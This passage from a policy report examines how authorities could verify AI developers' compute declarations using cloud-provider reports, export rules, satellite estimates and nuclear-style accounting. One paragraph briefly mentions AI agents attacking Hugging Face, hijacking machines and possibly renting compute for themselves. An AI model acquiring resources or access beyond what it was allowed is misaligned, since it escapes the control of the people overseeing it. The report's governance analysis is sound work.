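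| How many chips, of what type, for how long? | Billing records | Very good |
| How much training compute? | Chip-hours and the chips' peak speed | An upper limit, unless the provider also measures utilisation |
| Training, or answering users? | Power use and network traffic | Probably good, unless the customer disguises the work |
| Which model, trained on what, for what purpose? | None without the customer's code and data | – |

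The compute figure is the easiest to get. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) point out that providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. The bill for the 16,000 chips in the earlier example would show about 26.5 million chip-hours. Running at peak speed for that time, the chips would perform 9.5 × 10^25 operations, so the provider could rule out a higher total but couldn't confirm the actual 3.8 × 10^25.

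A provider can tell training from other work by looking at the traffic between chips. In a training run, thousands of chips work on one model and exchange their adjustments at every step, so the network inside the cluster is busy in a regular rhythm for weeks. Chips that answer users' questions mostly work in small groups and exchange data with the internet, and their load follows the time of day. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably develop reliable ways to recognise a large training run, but they count resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems. Reinforcement learning could be hard to recognise even if nobody is trying to evade detection, because a model's many attempts at a task look much like ordinary use. A classifier designed for pre-training might therefore miss a growing share of training.

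For now, a cloud provider could confirm the size of a training run without knowing whether it produced a chatbot or a weather model. Providers also can't verify what data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that customers will eventually be able to prove such things with "confidential computing", in which protected hardware certifies what it ran without revealing the contents.

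Provider records could also help check declarations of incidents, which are otherwise the hardest to verify. Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not whose system it was. If an attack comes from a rented server, the provider knows who pays for the server, although this will point to the wrong party if the agents have taken over someone else's machine. Egan and Heim add that an AI system might one day try to rent computing power for itself, so providers should verify that every large customer is a real legal entity.

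### From identity checks to a reporting proposal

A know-your-customer duty requires a business to find out who its customers are and, in some versions, to report what they do. Banks have had such duties for decades. Microsoft suggested applying the idea to AI, and Egan and Heim then worked it out in detail in 2023. They wanted cloud providers to verify the identity of customers above a compute threshold, keep records, and report those that matched high-risk profiles drawn up by the government.

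Their proposal aimed to warn the government of sudden advances in AI, wherever they happened, and to close a gap in the export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips but not from renting them. American law has mostly pursued the second aim, so it is of limited use for a monitoring system.

Biden's 2023 order also took up the idea, but only for foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report, generally within 15 days, any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model useful for malicious hacking. The department had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the department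 could revive them more easily than the reporting requirement.

Even if the rule had been in force, it would not have produced a second report on OpenAI or Anthropic, because it covered only foreign customers and both companies are American. Heim and colleagues recommended extending it to domestic customers. An international system would need this extension, since a large share of frontier developers and compute providers are in the same country.

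The next attempts focused on China. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, warned foreign data centres that training models for Chinese companies could require a licence if the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025). In January 2026 a new rule made some chip exports to China itself conditional on customer checks to guard against unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

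The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in the same month. It would extend export law to cover the use of chips through the cloud as well as their shipment. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bill has not become law. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill would in any case let BIS require licences, which is different from requiring providers to report training runs.

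### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, without waiting for Congress. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. It is an export control, and it does not require anyone to tell the US government how much compute a customer used or whether the customer trained a model with it.

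The rule applies to advanced chips, and servers containing them, going to a data centre outside the United States. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that BIS already used for single chips and now adds up across a data centre. The rule seems to count all such customers together, so ten Chinese companies that each rented 80 Nvidia H100 chips would exceed the limit.

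"Knowledge" of a prohibited use includes being aware of a high probability of one. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the seller has to obtain information on the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. The seller can rebut the presumption by resolving the doubt before it ships.

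This is the most useful part of the rule for designing a reporting system. Like the American rule that fills gaps in power-plant data with high figures, it penalizes missing information. A reporting law could do the same with large customers. If the provider can't establish who is behind one, the authority would presume that the customer is an undeclared frontier developer until someone shows otherwise.

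The duty continues after the sale, so a data centre that changes its customers can need a licence for chips it has owned for years. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a seller who ships without a licence must warn the buyer that one is necessary if the chips later serve such customers above the limit. Anyone already above the limit when the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

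The rule also introduces monthly reports on chip shipments. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its parent is American and the supplier reports the transaction. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the reports' contents: the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. These reports would be a good check on an American company's declaration of its chips in Malaysia, but they wouldn't show how it used them.

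It is uncertain how much of the rule will survive. BIS previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale questions whether the agency can regulate the service without a new statute. BIS also maintains that a 2023 control has always covered chips for data centres where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS advises companies to voluntarily disclose any violations that resulted from reading that control more narrowly. A provider that followed BIS's earlier advice might now hesitate to report more about its customers than it has to.

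### How small 12 million units is

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is 15,832. At that rating, 758 H100s are enough to exceed 12 million.

Dividing 12 million by 16 gives the peak speed of the whole group as 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation it would perform 3 × 10^17, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take

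10^26 / (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds

or about ten and a half years. The same chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in a little over a year and its lower one of 10^23 in four days. With 8-bit operations, all three times would be half as long.

A developer would need about 32,500 H100 chips, or 43 times the limit, to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. The rule therefore covers Chinese customers far smaller than any frontier developer, but no French or American customers of any size. It also counts capacity at a given moment, while compute thresholds count the total used over a whole training run. A provider could stay within the rule for years while a customer slowly trained a model that EU law covers.

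### Matching the two reports

Suppose that a country did require reports from providers, and that the developer in the earlier example rented its 16,000 chips from a single one. The authority might receive these two reports:

| | Developer's declaration | Provider's report |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Developer A | A subsidiary of A |
| Chips | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Dates | Training from 1 March to 8 May | Rental from 1 March to 30 June |
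| Pattern of use | – | Training until 20 May, then mostly traffic with the internet |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | At most 11 × 10^25 FLOP up to 20 May |

The authority must first confirm that both names belong to the same company, using an ownership check like the one in the November rule. The number of chips matches in both reports, and the declared total is well below the provider's upper limit. But the provider saw 12 more days of training than the developer declared, which would add about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Only the provider's report gives the authority a reason to ask about those days. The developer may have fine-tuned the model and forgotten to count that compute, or used the chips for a separate model too small to declare.

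If a provider reports a large run that nobody has declared, either the developer failed to declare it or the provider misclassified it. If a developer declares a run that no provider has reported, the provider may have failed to report it, or the developer may have used chips that the authority doesn't know about.

Comparing the provider's report with the customer's is much less useful if the provider gets its answers from the customer. A provider that doesn't know the purpose of a run might copy the customer's description onto the form, and the authority would then receive the same claim twice. The form should therefore separate what the provider measured from what the customer told it.

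### Where matching fails

Some of the largest developers, including Google and Meta, have no outside provider because they train models in their own data centres. Google also designs its own chips. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal computing, so that it couldn't avoid them by not calling itself a customer. The company would then have to keep proper records, but they wouldn't be independent, because its cloud and AI divisions report to the same chief executive. For these companies, the authority would have to rely on data from chip manufacturers, builders and electricity suppliers, which show only capacity.

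An outside cloud provider may own part of the AI company it reports on. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have both invested billions in Anthropic. If OpenAI gained $50 million by leaving a training run out of its report, as in the earlier example of deterrence, a shareholder with 27 per cent would in effect gain $13.5 million by not contradicting that report. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2025 that such partnerships can require the developer to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud, so the investor also earns money from the computing power it would have to report.

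A provider can have this conflict without owning shares in its customer. Oracle reportedly agreed in 2025 to sell OpenAI $300 billion of computing power over about five years, and a company with such a contract would hardly want to delay its customer's next model. The November rule has a similar weakness, because it relies on chip sellers to question data centres they want to sell to. Nvidia has even invested in CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys its chips.

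Still, a provider would find it harder to falsify a customer's chip-hours than to misdescribe what the chips were used for. An outside auditor examines the accounts that include its invoices, so if it reported half the true chip-hours, it would have to explain why the customer paid for twice as many. Nobody audits its judgment that a workload was "mostly inference", the industry's term for answering users, so an authority should trust the hours more than the label, particularly when the provider has a stake in the customer. The authority should also have the provider's billing system send the hours automatically, so that no manager has to decide whether to report an important customer.

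Resellers can also keep a provider from knowing who uses its chips. A large provider may rent 20,000 chips to a smaller cloud company, which rents them to a dozen others whose names the large provider doesn't know. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) distinguishes the customer who signs the contract from the one who ultimately benefits. The November rule covers indirect access, and Holland & Knight notes that it extends to a customer in an unlisted country who trains a model for a Chinese company. A reporting law could require each reseller to identify its own large customers to the authority, and forbid providers from dealing with resellers that don't. The authority would need to remove duplicates, or the same 20,000 chips would appear in its records twice.

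A developer can also divide its work among several providers, so that each sees only part of it. Splitting pre-training this way is awkward because the chips have to exchange so much data, but a developer could easily generate synthetic data on one cloud and train on another. The November rule adds up "linked data centers" that work as a single pooled resource, which stops a provider from dividing capacity among connected sites. It wouldn't help with unrelated clouds that each do part of the job.

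Egan and Heim suggest that providers work together to prevent evasion, and ask the government to explain what antitrust law would let them share. It would be simpler for each provider to report to the authority, which could add up each customer's use across providers without any provider learning about its rivals' customers. For this to work, providers would have to report customers whose use is well below the developers' threshold. If developers must declare runs above 10^26 FLOP and providers report every customer that uses more than 10^25 in a year, a developer would have to split such a run across at least ten providers to avoid being reported.

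### What banks' suspicious-activity reports cost

That lower threshold would catch many customers who are only running finished models, since about 800 H100 chips running all year at 40 per cent utilisation would reach 10^25 FLOP. Having providers report only the suspicious customers may not work well, because American banks have been under such a system since the 1990s and their experience is discouraging.

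A bank must send the Treasury a suspicious-activity report when it suspects that a transaction involves crime, usually within 30 days of noticing it. It can be fined heavily for failing to report, while the law protects it from customers' lawsuits if it reports someone who turns out to be innocent. Banks respond by reporting whenever they are in doubt. In the 2023 fiscal year the Treasury received about 4.6 million of these reports. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that they had filed more than 640,000 reports in 2017. At the median bank, about 4 per cent led to further contact from law enforcement. That figure understates the reports' value, since investigators can search them without telling the bank, but most of them probably never helped anyone.

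The economist Előd Takáts called this problem "crying wolf" in a 2011 paper. In his model, a higher fine for missed cases makes banks report more, until the authorities can no longer tell from the reports which cases matter. He concluded that fines can be too high as well as too low, and that a fee for each report could help.

The same would happen with compute because hidden training runs are presumably rare. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 large customers are hiding a run, and that providers report 4 of them but also 5 per cent of the innocent customers. The authority receives about 54 reports, of which 4 are right. If the fear of fines then leads providers to report all 5 offenders and a quarter of the innocent customers, the authority receives about 254 reports, of which only 2 per cent are right. It finds one more hidden run but also receives 199 more false alarms.

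Banks' reports on large cash transactions, by contrast, require no suspicion. Provider reports should mainly work the same way, giving a standard set of facts about every customer above a set size, which a computer at the authority can compare with the declarations. Providers could still report a suspicion, for instance when a customer asks them to delete usage records. But a provider should be fined only for leaving out facts it had, not for failing to guess what a customer was doing.

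### Privacy and trade

Customers may object that providers should not report them to the government. Egan and Heim reply that providers already hold the usage data, so reporting need not reduce privacy. But a customer who gives its provider information for billing has not agreed to share it with the state. A rival who learned the dates and size of a training run could also estimate when to expect the next model. A better argument for reporting is that it would cover only a limited number of very large commercial customers and leave out the content of their work. The law would have to set these limits and bar the authority from using the data for other purposes, such as tax investigations.

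Foreign governments and companies may worry more about Washington than about their cloud provider. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, especially to public bodies, and that developers might move to countries with weaker rules. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on cloud access for China partly because it would reduce American companies' market share and encourage China to build its own alternatives. They also saw an advantage in renting out computing power over selling chips, because a provider can cut off a customer's access at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip.

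Reports would be easier for other countries to accept if they didn't all go to the United States. Each data centre could report to the authority of the country it is in, and the international body could compare the reports. Malaysia is considering a step in this direction. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia would then have its own record of chips that American suppliers also report to BIS, and each government could check the other's figures.

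## Estimating training compute from outside the company

An authority can compare declarations with outside estimates even for developers without a cloud provider, such as Google and Meta. Researchers base these estimates on the figures companies publish, their models' performance, and the buildings and chips that training requires.

Epoch AI has documented its methods in detail, including the errors it expects. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, gives each entry one of three grades, according to its least certain figure:

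| Grade | 90% range | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | The developer published everything, or only the utilisation is missing |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | An important detail is ambiguous |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Researchers had to guess the hardware and training time |

An estimate can show that a model crossed a threshold only if it exceeds the threshold by more than its margin of error. An estimate of 10^25 FLOP that Epoch grades "speculative" has a range of about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26, which includes every threshold now in law except the EU's lowest. Epoch gives its GPT-4 estimate this grade because it relies on second-hand reports.

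### Published parameters and tokens

Epoch AI prefers to estimate compute from a model's parameter and token counts, because this avoids guessing how fully the hardware was used. But one missing input can make the estimate useless to a regulator. The developer of GLM-4, a Chinese model from 2024, said that it had trained the model on ten trillion tokens but apparently did not say how many parameters the model had. Epoch used a speculative figure of 200 billion from another source and estimated 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, accurate to within a factor of 10. The true figure could therefore be well below the EU's higher threshold or above California's.

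If a developer also discloses what hardware it used, outsiders can check whether its figures are consistent. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many people suspected it of understating its costs. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* tested the figures for V3, the base model for R1. DeepSeek said that 2,048 H800 chips took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens, or about 55 days for the full 14.8 trillion. To finish in that time, the chips would have needed a utilisation of about 23 per cent. Epoch found a figure this low plausible because the parts of such a model sit on different chips and exchange a lot of data. The check would have exposed an error if the result had been above 100 per cent, but it can't prove that DeepSeek's figures are true.

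DeepSeek had not published the cost of the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. Epoch estimated it from the number of training steps, the average length of the model's answers, and the number of answers per step. DeepSeek had not disclosed the last figure, so Epoch took it from the company's earlier work and warned that it was the largest source of uncertainty. Epoch estimated that the first phase used about 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and its best guess for the cost of all the training after V3 was about $1 million.

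Later that year DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Epoch's estimate was 3.4 times too high if DeepSeek's figure is right and covers the same work, but it is hard to tell whether it does. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 chips. At the $2 per chip-hour that Epoch assumed, this would cost only about $82,000, so the $294,000 probably includes other stages of training.

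### Chips and training time

Outsiders sometimes know roughly how many chips a developer used and for how long, even if it publishes nothing about the model. Suppose a company trained a model on 100,000 H100 chips for 90 days. With 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, the total would be

100,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Epoch gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical utilisation for large training runs. An outsider may also not know whether the run used the whole cluster or shared it with other work. The total, in units of 10^26 FLOP, could then be any of these:

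| Share of the cluster used | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| All | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

Even the lowest figure in the table is almost 12 times the EU's higher threshold of 10^25, so the company could not plausibly claim to have stayed below that threshold. But the lowest figure is only slightly above 10^26, and a less efficient run could have used less than 10^26. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of only 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training on H800s, and less for reinforcement learning. At 15 per cent on half the cluster, the total would be about 6 × 10^25. The company could also have trained with 8-bit numbers, as Epoch believes most frontier developers do, which would double every figure in the table if utilisation stayed the same.

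With 30,000 chips, the central estimate would be 9.2 × 10^25 and the range 3.5 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26. If the company declared 9 × 10^25, an outsider couldn't tell whether it had stayed below California's threshold. Settling such a dispute would require the developer's logs or a provider's measurements.

Even the number of chips and the training time are usually estimates. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. It based the chip count partly on satellite images of a Microsoft cluster in Arizona. These ranges give a total of 3.6 million to 16.5 million chip-days. The true value is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the highest is 4.6 times the lowest, and that range doesn't include the uncertainty about utilisation.

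### Benchmark scores, prices and speed

If the hardware is unknown too, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that corresponds to the model's score and combines the results from many benchmarks. Epoch used this method for some of the 33 models it lists as estimated to exceed 10^25 FLOP.

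This method estimates how much compute other developers would have needed to reach the same scores. DeepSeek's V3 clearly outperformed Meta's Llama 3 70B, although the Llama model took about twice as much compute to train. A curve fitted only to Llama models would therefore have overestimated V3's compute by more than a factor of two. Epoch tries to avoid this error by comparing models with similar efficiency, but a developer accused of under-reporting could still reply that it had found a better training method. A high score is therefore a good reason to ask about a model's compute, but it is poor evidence that the developer's declaration is false.

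Prices and response speed are weaker evidence still. A larger model needs more operations to generate each token, so it tends to be slower and more expensive. But its speed also depends on the chips and on how many users share them, and its price includes a profit margin. In early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's comparable o1 cost $60. Epoch thought most of the difference was probably OpenAI's mark-up.

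### Data centres seen from above

AI data centres produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centres explains how to estimate a site's power from such images. Researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. They then calculate

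IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

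Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 per cent of that figure. This range overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had tuned the model on the same reference data. Epoch also found that about 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a more useful guide. Larger mistakes happen when researchers misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model can't assess Amazon's standard data centres, because they have no obvious fans outside.

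Researchers then have to convert power into a number of chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, and by Epoch's factors the rest of its server and the other IT equipment roughly double that to 1.45 kilowatts. The 100,000 chips in the worked example would need about 145 megawatts. If an outsider inferred the number of chips from the cooling equipment, an error of a factor of 1.4 either way would widen the range for training compute from 1.2–3.8 × 10^26 to about 0.8–5.4 × 10^26, which puts the lower end below 10^26. Epoch also usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

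Permits and power contracts can confirm or correct an estimate. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their backup generators, and the applications often state the generators' total capacity. This capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly far below it. Permits can also differ from what a company installs. At Colossus 1, Elon Musk's first AI data centre in Memphis, the original permit covered 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed as many as 35, according to Cleanview, a commercial tracker. Suppliers' order books can also provide evidence. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* used the order book of a publicly traded turbine rental company, in which Musk's company xAI accounted for 1,140 megawatts.

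Outside estimates can also expose exaggeration. In January 2026 Musk announced that the second Memphis site, Colossus 2, had reached one gigawatt. Epoch's analysis of satellite images found cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware (*Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*). Companies may want to impress investors with their capacity but play it down to a regulator, so an authority should compare what they tell both.

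By June the site had grown. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* calculated from a share-offering filing that the servers there drew at least 830 megawatts. Its own estimates of IT power were about 850 megawatts from the cooling equipment and 900 from the turbines. IT power includes equipment outside the servers, for which Epoch usually adds 14 per cent. This raises the filing's figure to 946 megawatts, the same figure as on Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page in August. On that basis, the estimate from cooling was about 10 per cent too low and the one from the turbines 5 per cent.

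### Chips sold

Researchers can also estimate how many chips exist in total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of chip sales starts with the computing revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter, splits it among chip generations using the company's comments to investors, and divides each share by an estimated price. This gave 4.3 million Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures of 4 million and 3 million, excluding China.

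The Hopper estimate partly depended on Huang's figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that Epoch later fixed an error that had made its prices too high. The corrected count was above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch raised its price assumptions slightly. This is a sensible way to improve an estimate, but it makes the estimate less useful for checking Nvidia's statement.

Less information is available about other chip makers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips as the least certain. An authority could also look further up the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components estimates the supply of processed silicon wafers, advanced packaging and high-speed memory. The scarcest of these limits the total number of AI chips that all manufacturers could have made.

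### How close the estimates have come

| What researchers estimated | Outside estimate | Disclosed figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training R1 from V3 | $1 million | $294,000 | 240% too high |
| Hopper chips sold by October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell chips sold by October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| IT power of Colossus 2, from cooling | 850 MW | About 946 MW | 10% too low |
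| Cooling capacity of a Google building | 210.5 MW | About 212 MW | 1% too low |

The estimates of chips and power were within 15 per cent of the disclosed figures, while the only estimate of training compute was off by more than a factor of three. One case is too few to establish a typical error, but estimates of training compute are likely to be less accurate because outsiders can see a building but not a training run. The disclosed figures used to check the estimates also came from the companies themselves. A figure in a filing for a share offering deserves more trust than one in a speech, because investors can sue if it is false.

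As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an outside estimate of training compute for that year's closed frontier models. Epoch would probably grade such an estimate as speculative unless the developer disclosed more. Open models may be no better documented. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its site as of May 2026 and found that few developers stated what hardware they had trained on.

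### Finding undeclared data centres

All these estimates of power start with a known site. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list five ways to look for an undeclared one without its government's consent, and ways to evade each:

| Source | What might reveal the site | How the operator could avoid this |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Cooling equipment and waste heat | Build underground; pump the heat into a large body of water |
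| Electricity data | A large load that nobody has explained | Build inside a power plant |
| Customs records | More chips arriving than declared sites need | Use older or locally made chips |
| Financial records | Large payments to chip makers | Buy through shell companies |
| Insiders | Employees, contractors or neighbours | Keep the project small and secret |

An operator would have to evade all five at once, and some ways of evading them create new risks of exposure. Building underground, for instance, takes more contractors, any of whom might talk. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that rough energy measurements may reveal only large violations. Grid data would also miss a site that generates its own power, as Colossus 2 does in part, although aerial photographs can show the turbines.

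Epoch's searches show how this works for ordinary data centres. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. To tell a data centre from a warehouse, the researchers look for cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. While looking for a Meta site in one business park, they came across data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

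However, these companies weren't hiding, and in Mississippi a newspaper had told the researchers where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several verification methods for future agreements, which seems the right role for them. Epoch estimates that, even without deliberate concealment, its database covers only 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30 to 78 per cent, and says that data centres under 100 megawatts could make up a significant share of the rest.

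Many small sites are therefore much harder to find than one large one. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run. Twenty such sites would hold the 100,000 chips in the worked example, and each would need only about 7 megawatts of IT power. Finding one site in imagery would not necessarily reveal the others. Splitting up the chips would slow the connections between them, which would probably lower their utilisation, and would give the operator more staff, suppliers and electricity contracts to keep secret.

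Someone would still have to supply the chips for all twenty sites. An authority could subtract the chips it has located from those sold and look for the rest, but sales estimates are too rough for this. Epoch's Blackwell count was 460,000 chips below Nvidia's figure, a gap more than four times the 100,000 chips in the example. The authority would need the manufacturers' own records, preferably with serial numbers, to notice that 100,000 chips were missing.

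### What capacity does not reveal

Even a perfect count of chips would not show who used them or for what. SpaceXAI alone owns the Colossus 2 data centre, but Epoch AI lists three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor. Epoch's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, and the contracts that divide up a data centre are often secret.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity available to five large AI developers. It estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. That estimate is relatively well founded because OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its computing uses. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides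 its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

Outsiders depend on reported figures to work out how a developer divides its computing capacity. Based on these, Epoch thinks that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users. Probably only a small part of the research and training compute went into the training runs that produced released models. Denain and Wu estimated that such runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and training compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that had published their spending when they went public. The rest of the spending went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The final runs' share of actual operations may be higher than their share of spending, because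 they tend to keep chips busier than experiments do.

A company of this size could hide a training run among its ordinary work. With 8-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, 1.7 million H100s could perform about 10^28 operations in 90 days. An undeclared run of 10^26 would use 1 per cent of that, which is much smaller than the possible error in Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's total capacity, about 25 per cent in either direction.

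## Reconciling the accounts and following up a discrepancy

An authority may have three figures for the same cluster, and they will rarely agree. For example, a developer might declare 200 million chip-hours for a quarter, while the provider's meters indicate 216 million and researchers who counted the cooling units estimate between 154 and 302 million. After checking that all three figures cover the same chips and dates, the analyst can set aside the researchers' estimate, because its range includes both of the others. That leaves a gap of 16 million chip-hours between the developer's figure and the provider's. Whether that gap is significant depends on how accurately the hours were measured.

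### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have a standard calculation for this problem:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

According to the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, the result should be zero for items that can be counted, and any other figure points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. Loose material, such as plutonium dissolved in acid, can't be counted, so inspectors compare the result with the measurement error.

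An AI authority would need both kinds of account. Chips are items, so if a company declares 100,000 and inspectors find 99,900, someone has to explain the missing hundred. Chip-hours are more like loose material:

| | Nuclear material | Chip-hours in the example (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Material measured at the start | 100,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 216 |
| Receipts | Deliveries | Hours from newly installed chips: 0 |
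| Removals | Shipments and waste | Declared training, experiments and service to users: 200 |
| Closing stock | Material measured at the end | Hours when the meters show idle chips: 0 |
| Unaccounted for | | 16 |

The comparison fails in one respect, because inspectors who doubt a plutonium measurement can repeat it a week later, whereas an unused chip-hour leaves nothing to measure. The authority therefore needs meters that run throughout the period.

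### What a 5 per cent error can hide

Suppose the error in the whole account has a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the total, or 10.8 million chip-hours. The missing 16 million are then about 1.5 standard deviations. An honest company would show a shortfall at least this large about one time in 14. An authority that investigates only shortfalls above two standard deviations, or 21.6 million chip-hours, would not investigate this one.

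But H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation could do a lot of training in 16 million hours:

(1.6 × 10^7) × 3,600 seconds × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than twice the EU's higher threshold.

How accurate the account has to be depends on the size of the run the authority wants to find. If it accepts false alarms in 5 per cent of honest accounts and wants to catch 95 per cent of hidden runs, the missing hours must come to about 3.3 standard deviations:

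| Hidden run | Chip-hours needed | Standard deviations at 5% error | Largest acceptable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 0.6 | 1% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 6.5 | 10% |

The same meters could therefore work well for California's threshold but be almost useless for the EU's. For a company as large as OpenAI, even a 1 per cent error over 90 days could hide computing equal to about five times the EU's threshold. An AI authority should keep a separate account for each data centre, as nuclear plants do for separate areas.

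Closing the accounts monthly would help detect a company that took the hours quickly. The error for one month is 3.6 million hours, so if a company took all 16 million in one month, that month's account would be more than four standard deviations short. If it took a third each month, every account would again be only 1.5 standard deviations short. At that rate, it could take 16 million hours every quarter, enough for about 9 × 10^25 FLOP after a year.

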